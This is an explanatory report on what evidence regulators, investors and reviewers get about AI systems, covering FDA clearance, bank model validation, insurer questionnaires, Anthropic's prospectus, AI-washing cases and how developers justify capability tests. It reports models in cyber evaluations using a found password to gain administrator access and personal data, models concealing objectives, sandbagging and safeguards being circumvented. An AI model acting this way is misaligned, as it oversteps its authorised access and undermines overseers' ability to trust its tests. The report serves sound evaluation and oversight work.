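The predicate does not have to use AI. Under the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use if, among other conditions, it doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The scan company might therefore compare its neural network with older software that uses fixed rules to look for shadows.

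Equivalence is a relative standard. If the older software finds 88% of cases, a new tool that also finds 88%, with no more false alarms, has a good argument for clearance, whether or not 88% is enough for patients. The comparison protects patients from a product that is clearly worse than what hospitals already have. The AI Act has no reference product, so it doesn't provide this protection directly.

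### What the FDA wants to know about test data

The 2025 document is the FDA's most detailed account of the evidence it wants for AI devices, but it is a draft, and Mirto and colleagues still listed it as one in 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-List" of guidance it intends to publish as resources permit. The main guidance the FDA has finalized is narrower and lets a manufacturer agree certain updates with the FDA in advance (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

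Final guidance isn't binding either. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance indicates a recommendation, and companies may meet the law in another way. A company that ignores the draft still takes a risk, because the FDA will judge its application.

According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the draft recommends that the company describe how it collected and labelled the training and test scans, how it kept the two sets independent, and how well they represent the intended patients. The company should also describe the reference standard, the method used to determine who is really ill, so that a reviewer can tell whether the 95% figure measures only agreement with radiologists.

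Two of the recommendations address errors that can go unnoticed even in a well-kept file. The company may clean its training data, for example by removing poor images, but not its test data, which would stop an analyst from quietly dropping the 20 unreadable scans. The test data should also come from different sites than the training data, so that a model gains no advantage from having learned to recognise a hospital instead of a disease.

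The FDA also wants evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant groups similarly, including groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. An overall figure can hide large differences between them. Suppose the tool flags 380 of 400 ill patients, a sensitivity of 95%. If it flags 349 of the 360 patients under 75 (97%), it flags only 31 of the 40 older patients (78%). A hospital with many elderly patients would want to know the sensitivity for that group.

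The company should test the device with users as well as testing the software. FDA Law Blog notes that validation should show that users can work with the device and understand it. This is less demanding than showing that radiologists diagnose better with the tool than without it. A radiologist might understand the tool's flag and still overlook a tumour elsewhere on the scan because the tool hadn't marked it.

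### The scan tool in Europe and the US

Suppose the company takes its 95% claim to both markets after August 2028, using the 510(k) route in the US.

In Europe, the notified body examines the quality-management system and the technical file. Where its task requires it, the AI Act also lets the notified body access the training and test data, ask for further tests, and run its own if it isn't satisfied with the company's. These checks could establish whether the company followed its procedure and reported its results correctly. For instance, comparing the list of patients with the list of outputs could reveal the missing 20 scans. But the notified body doesn't have to run tests every time, and if it only reads the reports, it will see the signed 95% figure but not the missing scans.

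Even a thorough European check doesn't establish whether 95% is good enough, because the company chose that threshold. It also gives little evidence of how well the product will work at a hospital whose scanner or patients differ from those in the test data. The Act requires data that suit the intended setting, but data that are "sufficiently representative" of European hospitals in general may not be representative of a particular hospital in Porto.

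In the US, FDA reviewers compare the tool with its predicate. They normally work from the company's data and analyses instead of running the software themselves, so they too depend on accurate reporting. If the company follows the draft guidance, reviewers will see results from outside the training hospitals and for different groups of patients, which are better evidence about operating conditions than a single average. They still won't know how the tool will perform in a particular clinic. Clearance means that the tool compares well with the predicate, but a company can easily misstate this in a brochure as "FDA-cleared to find 95% of cases".

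A hospital can study the American evidence more easily than the European. The FDA publishes summaries of 510(k) clearances, and its draft guidance includes a sample summary with a model card, a short standard description of a model's purpose, data and performance. The European technical file is confidential, although the instructions for use must contain accuracy figures. A company doesn't have to show in either market that patients live longer because a hospital bought the tool, unless it makes that claim.

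### How banks validate their models

Banks were documenting statistical models long before language models existed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It divides validation, the check on whether a model works as intended, into three parts. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, they work roughly as follows:

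- **Conceptual soundness:** Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. They might ask why the model uses an applicant's postcode, or whether its data include a recession.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** Staff check whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis:** The bank compares predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 4% of 5,000 borrowers would default, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If it sees 300, something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed.

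Outcomes analysis gives strong evidence because borrowers eventually repay or default, which shows whether the prediction was right. But the bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects thousands of people can look excellent on the loans it approved.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the new guidance keeps all three parts. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. This rule is sensible but hard to follow without the vendor's help, because a bank can't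 examine assumptions it hasn't seen, even if it can compare the model's predictions with actual defaults.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks normally validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

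The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Its examples are financial losses, errors in financial reports and bad management decisions, and don't include harm to rejected applicants. Other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending, protect applicants, but a bank could validate its model well by this guidance's standards and still treat some of them unfairly.

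### Generative AI in banks

The April guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to rely on their general risk management instead. If a bank replaced its model for predicting loan defaults with an agent built on a language model, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the lending decision was the same.

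The OCC announced in April that the agencies would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In November it gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean everything that used to be called AI. Examiners are to look harder at systems whose failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

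The OCC's supervisory framework for banks' use of "super intelligence" has sixteen components, including testing, human oversight, vendors and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. That is good advice for a payments agent, which could handle 99.9% of transfers correctly and still lose a large sum on the rest. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, according to the law firm. The OCC describes its "assurance" pillar as evidence that controls continue to work. That evidence covers only the bank's processes unless the bank also tests what the agent does.

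State bank supervisors have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners inspecting banks' use of AI, as Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and most US banks are well below the federal guidance's $30 billion threshold, so state examiners' questions may matter more to many banks than the federal guidance.

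### The insurance regulators' questionnaire

US insurers answer to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In March 2026, 12 states began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a questionnaire for finding out how insurers use AI. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists its four parts:

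- Exhibit A measures how much the insurer uses AI.
- Exhibit B covers governance and risk assessment, as a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data behind the models.

States could choose whether to take part. A commissioner confirmed that the association has no authority to make them pilot the tool, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2025). Most participating states chose one to ten insurers each, according to the NAIC (2026). They used the insurers' answers in several kinds of review, including examinations of insurers' finances and of how they treat customers. Regulators planned to start with Exhibit A and use the other exhibits where they wanted more detail.

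The pilot ran until September, when the association widened its scope to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026) gives its new name as the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The timetable in Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* scheduled revisions for September and October and adoption for the association's November meeting.

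GovAgentic interprets the pilot as requiring technical documentation instead of policy summaries. That description fits Exhibits C and D better than Exhibit B, which an insurer can complete as a checklist. The chief executive of an AI vendor, writing in Coverager, describes the questionnaire as a preview of what regulators may ask, not a pass-fail test.

He also notes that Exhibit C covers the systems that the insurer itself considers high-risk. An insurer that underestimates the risk of the model it uses to reject claims could leave it out, and the regulator would get no details about it. Exhibit A partly solves this problem. If it shows that the insurer uses AI to handle claims, but Exhibit C contains no claims model, the examiner can ask about the omission.

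## What evidence do investors ask for, and what do they get?

Unlike insurance examiners, people who buy shares in an AI developer mostly have to rely on what it publishes. US securities law penalizes companies for misleading investors, but no Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule specifically requires them to disclose evaluation results. Investors see the results if a company volunteers them, or if omitting them would make its other statements misleading.

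### What US securities law requires

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC and give buyers a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

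Suppose the scan company goes public and its prospectus says the tool finds 95% of cases, but the true figure is 90% once the 20 unreadable scans are included. If the difference is material, investors who bought shares can sue even though nobody lied. They have a much weaker case if the prospectus only calls the tool "highly accurate", so a cautious lawyer has good reason to take the number out.

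In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. A developer that writes "we believe our model is safe" without having tested it could be liable. This is probably the closest securities law comes to requiring evaluation evidence, but investors enforce it through lawsuits, after they have lost money.

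Companies must also list risk factors, the material reasons the investment is speculative or risky. The SEC discourages generic warnings but doesn't ask companies how likely each risk is or what tests they ran to find out.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to speak for investors, recommended in December 2025 that companies also define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do, and report its material effects on their operations and on consumers. The committee did not ask for test results. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, preferred to rely on existing rules, which already cover anything material, and warned against writing new ones for every new technology. Those rules do cover AI, but they leave each company to judge what is material, so two developers with similar test results can disclose very different amounts.

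SEC staff review prospectuses and can privately press companies, through comment letters, to support their claims. In June 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the division responsible, said his staff looked at whether a company says what it means by AI, describes risks specific to its own business, and has a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. A company that calls its product the most accurate on the market may therefore have to justify that claim to the staff.

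The SEC publishes this correspondence no earlier than 20 business days after a review ends, so people who buy shares in an offering usually see it after they have paid.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the offering that followed as the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), which allowed the sale to go ahead but did not imply approval of the prospectus's contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

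The risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Several concern evaluations and safeguards. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quote many of the relevant passages. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers a 2 November amendment to the filing.

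| Statement in the filing | Reported by | What an investor would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons | ABC News | The tests, the scores, and how well people do without the model |
| People have got around the safeguards before and may do so again | ABC News | The number of attempts and how many succeeded |
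| Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Nolan | Trials in which someone plants a hidden objective and testers try to find it |
| Models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations | Mills | The transcripts, and a search by someone other than Anthropic |
| Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration of progress by AI | Rijo | The internal estimates behind the statement |

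The statement about measuring alignment (whether a model's aims match those its developer intended) matters most to anyone relying on later test results. If Anthropic reports next year that its tests found no serious misalignment, investors will have to ask whether the models improved or the tests got worse. Anthropic also says in the filing that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work". An evaluation that a model helped design or score could therefore share the model's faults.

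The document is much more exact about finances. The November amendment reports third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo. Accounting rules define each of these figures, whereas no comparable rules exist for counting safeguard failures. The interim figures are unaudited, but an auditor will check the full-year accounts.

### Four incidents and 481 million transcripts

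The filing's account of the cybersecurity incidents is among its most concrete safety disclosures. According to Mills, in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

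How far an investor should rely on that finding depends on how Anthropic searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published seven weeks before the filing, describes the search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and reported three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

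Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This search is far better than the first one, and finding all four known incidents again counts in its favour. But Anthropic already knew about those four when it designed the search, so finding them is weaker evidence of how the method would do on an unfamiliar kind of incident. The reviewer was itself a Claude model, judging the behaviour of other Claude models. An investor can't repeat the search, because the transcripts belong to Anthropic.

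All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. These conditions make the incidents weak evidence about how often customers will see such behaviour. However, there is strong evidence here that a developer can make serious mistakes in running its own tests.

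### Safety commitments an investor can't enforce

Anthropic's main safety commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the company can change it. It released version 3.0 in February, and by August its *Risk Report* (2026) listed further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may soon meet one of the policy's definitions. Investors learn something important about the pace of its research from this warning, but it depends on Anthropic's own definition and estimates.

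The prospectus also acknowledges a conflict between safety and commercial success. In a passage Mills quotes, it says capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

Anthropic's fuller argument for safety is in its risk report. The report's section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that models may be able to tell they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than the company believes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

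Putting the evidence in a separate document also changes what investors would normally have to prove if they sued over it. Section 11 covers only the registration statement and anything a company incorporates into it. Shareholders suing over a false statement in a separate safety report would normally have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule, and prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

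Outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to provide more evidence by voting, either. Anthropic says a company organised by its founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, so a proposal to publish evaluation results would get at most 49.9% without that company's support. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. The trust is supposed to help balance profit against Anthropic's public-benefit purpose, but it doesn't answer to outside shareholders.

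### Do the warnings inform investors or protect the company?

Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid". One reason to take it seriously is that Anthropic can be held liable for the risk factors it gives to people deciding whether to buy. Its public warnings about AI, by contrast, had long helped its brand, as The State of AI, a news site, points out.

The same liability gives a company reason to warn about everything. A buyer who later sues over a misuse incident will have to explain why 90 pages on misuse and other dangers were not enough notice. A long list of risks also commits the company to little, because the risks seldom come with probabilities. The prospectus's passage on existential risk, quoted by ABC News, begins with "Concerns have been raised". According to Nolan, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That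 estimate would be more useful to an investor than the sentence in the prospectus.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thinks much of the text in such filings is boilerplate, but that some parts still matter.

Investors can find the informative parts of a filing by asking whether each sentence would have changed if the facts had. Anthropic could not have described four break-ins if there had been none, whereas any frontier developer could warn that people may misuse its models, whatever its tests had found. The sentence about imminent acceleration was also missing from the first filing, and Anthropic added it a week later. Those disclosures inform investors even if lawyers included them for protection. Companies have a legal reason to be specific, since some courts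 have held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead when it has already happened. Anthropic avoids that problem by writing that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

The warnings didn't deter buyers. The day before pricing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The company and its selling shareholders then offered 980 million at $83. The price doesn't show whether investors read the warnings and accepted the risk or didn't read them at all.

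### Financial exposure and harm to others

A prospectus covers what investors could lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it barely covers risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement about the severe risks of the company's work. Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose organisation led the effort, say the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories.

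When a company has to pay for the damage it does, its investors are exposed to the harm it causes others, but only up to the value of the company. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. An investor who cares only about that loss would pay for much less testing than the public would want. Insurance may not cover the remaining damage. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

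Financial exposure and harm also call for different evidence. An investor estimating financial exposure needs to know about lawsuits, contracts, insurance cover and how quickly customers would leave after an incident. Estimating harm requires test results, incident records and an idea of who would be hurt. A model that gives bad medical advice could look low-risk on the financial evidence for years if the people it advises never find out that the advice was bad.

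### AI washing

AI washing means making false or unsupported statements to investors or customers about what a company's AI does. Most of the cases US authorities have brought involve claims far simpler than Anthropic's. The table draws on the authorities' orders, complaints and announcements.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
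| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser and offered AI-driven forecasts | The claims were false | $175,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
| Pieces Technologies | Its hospital software made less than one severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Settlement without a fine, with duties to explain its metrics (Texas, 2024) |
| Presto Automation | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order without a fine (SEC, 2025) |
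| Nate | Its shopping app completed purchases with AI | The automation rate was effectively zero, and contract workers did the work | Criminal and civil charges against the founder (2025) |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Tests on general text found 53% | Order to have evidence for such claims (Federal Trade Commission, 2025) |

Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. The fines are small enough that a company might treat them as a marketing expense. Nate's founder could face a more serious penalty, because prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. According to the SEC, Nate had raised more than $42 million.

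An investor could have exposed Nate by checking a handful of purchases. Suppose the investor had heard that the app automated 90% of purchases, picked three at random and watched how the company processed them. If the claim were true, the chance that all three were handled manually would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With five purchases, it would be one in 100,000. The investor would have needed to see the company's side of the transaction, since a customer's screen looks much the same whether software or a worker in the Philippines fills in the form. Prosecutors say the founder restricted access to the real automation rate. When a company refuses to share such a figure, the refusal gives an investor some reason to doubt its claims.

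Workado's claim was almost as easy to test. On 100 documents, half of them written by AI, a detector that is 98% accurate should classify about 98 correctly, while random guessing would get about 50 right. But Workado's model was trained mainly on academic writing, so testing it on student essays might have made it look much more accurate than it was for most customers.

Small samples don't help to test a claim like the one Pieces made. If its software made a severe error in one of every 10,000 outputs, ten times the advertised rate, an investor who checked 1,000 outputs would still have about a 90% chance of finding none. Spot checks can expose a company whose AI doesn't exist, but they can't show that a real system is as safe as its developer says.

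### What large shareholders ask for

Some large investors have reasons to care about harm to others. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies can't escape an AI disaster by selling its shares in one of them, because the damage would reach the rest of its portfolio. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to be open about how they design, train and test their systems. Openness about testing could mean anything from a one-paragraph description to full results, and a short description would probably satisfy most shareholders.

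Shareholder proposals are often about policies. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines they had adopted. About 37.5% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix supported the request, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. If the proposals had passed, shareholders would have received evidence about the companies' processes, but probably no error rates for their AI systems.

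Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft for something closer to evaluation evidence in 2023. It proposed that Microsoft report on the risks that misinformation generated or spread with AI posed to the company's finances and, separately, to public welfare. It also wanted to know how Microsoft would measure whether its remedies worked. Only about a fifth of votes supported the proposal.

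### What private investors can ask for

Venture capital firms and other private investors negotiate with a company before investing, so they can make access to evidence a condition of the deal. Many use due-diligence questionnaires. In 2024, CSIRO, Australia's science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity published a framework for investors with ten indicators of responsible AI governance, such as board accountability and the tracking of AI incidents. The framework helps investors compare many companies quickly, but most of its indicators concern process, as does any management-system certificate a company might attach to its questionnaire answers.

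Nate could have given an investor good answers to most questions of that kind. A policy on human oversight would have been technically accurate, because people were overseeing every purchase. Nate would have found it harder to satisfy a request for 50 transactions that the investor chose from last month's log.

For a frontier model, the equivalent request would be for complete results from tests the investor chose, along with the failed runs and scoring rules. Investors putting in several billion dollars can afford to hire people to interpret this material. A confidentiality agreement will usually cover their findings, so people who later buy their shares on the stock market won't see what they found.

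## How do developers justify their choice of tests?

Investors who can choose the tests still need a reason for their choice. Nobody can safely test whether a model would contribute to a biological attack, so developers test it on something harmless that is easier to score, and use the result to argue how dangerous the model is. The argument starts with a threat model (who might cause the harm and how), moves through a claim, a proxy task that stands in for the dangerous one, elicitation and a threshold, and ends with a decision.

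### From a feared harm to a release decision

A developer might claim, for example, that a model gives novices no meaningful help towards causing serious biological harm. The table draws on the testing process that Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe in *Declare and Justify*.

| Link | In the example | Assumption | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
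| Threat model | An untrained person asks a chatbot for the knowledge they lack | The developer hasn't missed a more important route to the harm | Biologists and security experts search for missing routes |
| Claim | "No meaningful help" beyond what a search engine gives | "Novice" and "meaningful" have definite meanings | Definitions fixed before the test |
| Proxy task | Troubleshooting harmless laboratory procedures | A model that fails at this can't help with the real thing | An expert account of why nobody can do without the skill |
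| Elicitation | Testers use a version that doesn't refuse, with tools and many attempts | Testers get at least as much out of the model as a misuser would | Testers with more access and skill than the misuser |
| Threshold | A score below that of human experts | Below that score, the help is negligible | Trials of novices with and without the model |
| Decision | Release, add safeguards or hold back | Managers act on the result | A rule written in advance, and records of past decisions |

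For a low score on a proxy test to be good evidence of safety, the skill tested has to be necessary for the harm. If novices can't succeed without fixing failed procedures, a very low score on fixing them supports the developer's claim that the model is safe. The score means much less if novices could hire a technician to do it. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because a novice may still fail for other reasons, but the developer can no longer use the test as reassurance.

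Elicitation matters because a model may score low only because testers made too little effort to draw out its abilities. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt. Someone who can ask ten times and recognise the right answer has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of getting it. A tester who asks only once would report 20%, which is accurate but not very relevant to what that person can get from the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that readers of published results often can't tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that were switched on during the test.

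The threshold in the table is common, but leading models have started to pass it. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of six chemical and biological tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, so by this threshold the tests could no longer rule out the danger. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

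A developer in that position can test the claim about novices much more directly with a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others use ordinary tools such as internet search. The task still has to be a harmless substitute for the real one. The developer must also decide in advance how large an increase counts as meaningful. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% with it, a company can truthfully report the increase as either five percentage points or 50%.

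Alternatively, the developer can change the claim from "the model can't help" to "the model could help, but our safeguards stop it". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company judged that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, with stronger safeguards. From that point, tests of the safeguards matter more to the decision than further tests of the model's abilities.

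### Should developers have to state their assumptions?

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. They argue that unless developers defend these assumptions, a result supports no conclusion beyond the specific test.

They think developers could, at least in principle, justify the main assumptions behind tests for misuse by people. Experts can work out which routes a human attacker would find, and testers can give themselves more access to the model than an attacker would have. These comparisons with people don't help much when a model causes harm on its own, because it might find a route that no person has considered, succeed without the skill that the proxy measures, or deliberately underperform on the tests.

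Predicting the dangers of the next model requires still more assumptions. Developers look for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop in time if they find them. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can show that precursors generally come first, or that developers will have enough time to act when they do. Both abilities could appear in the same training run.

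Their proposal is much more demanding for high-risk systems, whose development would have to stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Since they argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, this rule would probably halt work on the most capable models. People who think the benefits of continuing outweigh the risk will reject the rule, but they could still accept the duty to publish.

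That duty would require little work, and the EU's Code of Practice already contains a similar one: companies must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their justification would fail. Lawyers might respond with a long list of generic assumptions, much like the risk factors in a prospectus. Reviewers could guard against this by asking, for each assumption, what the company would do differently if that assumption were false.

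### Do benchmarks measure what they are meant to?

The justification also fails if the test doesn't measure the ability it is named after. This is the problem of construct validity, which also arose with the chest-scan tool. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" and "harmlessness" in language models are similar.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well researchers deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. They found that:

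- 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 12% took all their questions from whatever data were readily available, and another 27% took some
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to

Convenient data can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

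The 53% is probably generous, because the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design reflected what users want. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most of these benchmarks come from academic research, so the percentages don't describe the private tests that developers use for dangerous abilities. Still, the percentages suggest that an official should ask for evidence of validity instead of assuming that a published benchmark has it.

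Running several benchmarks is a weaker safeguard than it looks because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, measures can agree because they share the same bias. A model might score well on five multiple-choice biology tests by recalling textbooks, without any of them showing whether it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

### What published test reports leave out

Outsiders can judge these choices only if the developer describes them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

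- the threat the test relates to
- how the developer built and scored the test
- elicitation
- the model's results
- a baseline, usually human performance
- how the developer interpreted the results

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test. A developer could therefore get full marks for describing a useless test in detail, although readers could see from the description that the test was useless.

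Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a person or a model may do the grading), which leaves 23 to score. Reed and colleagues applied them to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully for at least one test. The share met for any single test was lower. Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to a test, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

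No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the model's capabilities were elicited, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning.

All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, which didn't exist when the companies published their reports. The scorers let the companies comment on the grades. They had picked companies that were unusually open at the time, so a wider sample would probably have scored worse.

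Details of a test that look minor can change the conclusion. One test in OpenAI's report covered problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models in a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a gain in ability, and a reader who saw only the equal scores would have concluded that o3 was no more worrying than o1.

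OpenAI reported which format it used, and the recommendation to use the harder one came later. But a less scrupulous developer could try several formats and publish the most reassuring result. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of looking safe on any one version of a test. If the developer tries five independent versions and reports the safest-looking result, the chance that the model looks safe rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is why STREAM asks whether the developer registered in advance what would count against its conclusion.

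The UK AI Security Institute advises evaluators to describe each test separately, including how they elicited the model's capabilities. In the US, NIST consulted until March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks. Both sets of guidance are voluntary.

### Safety cases

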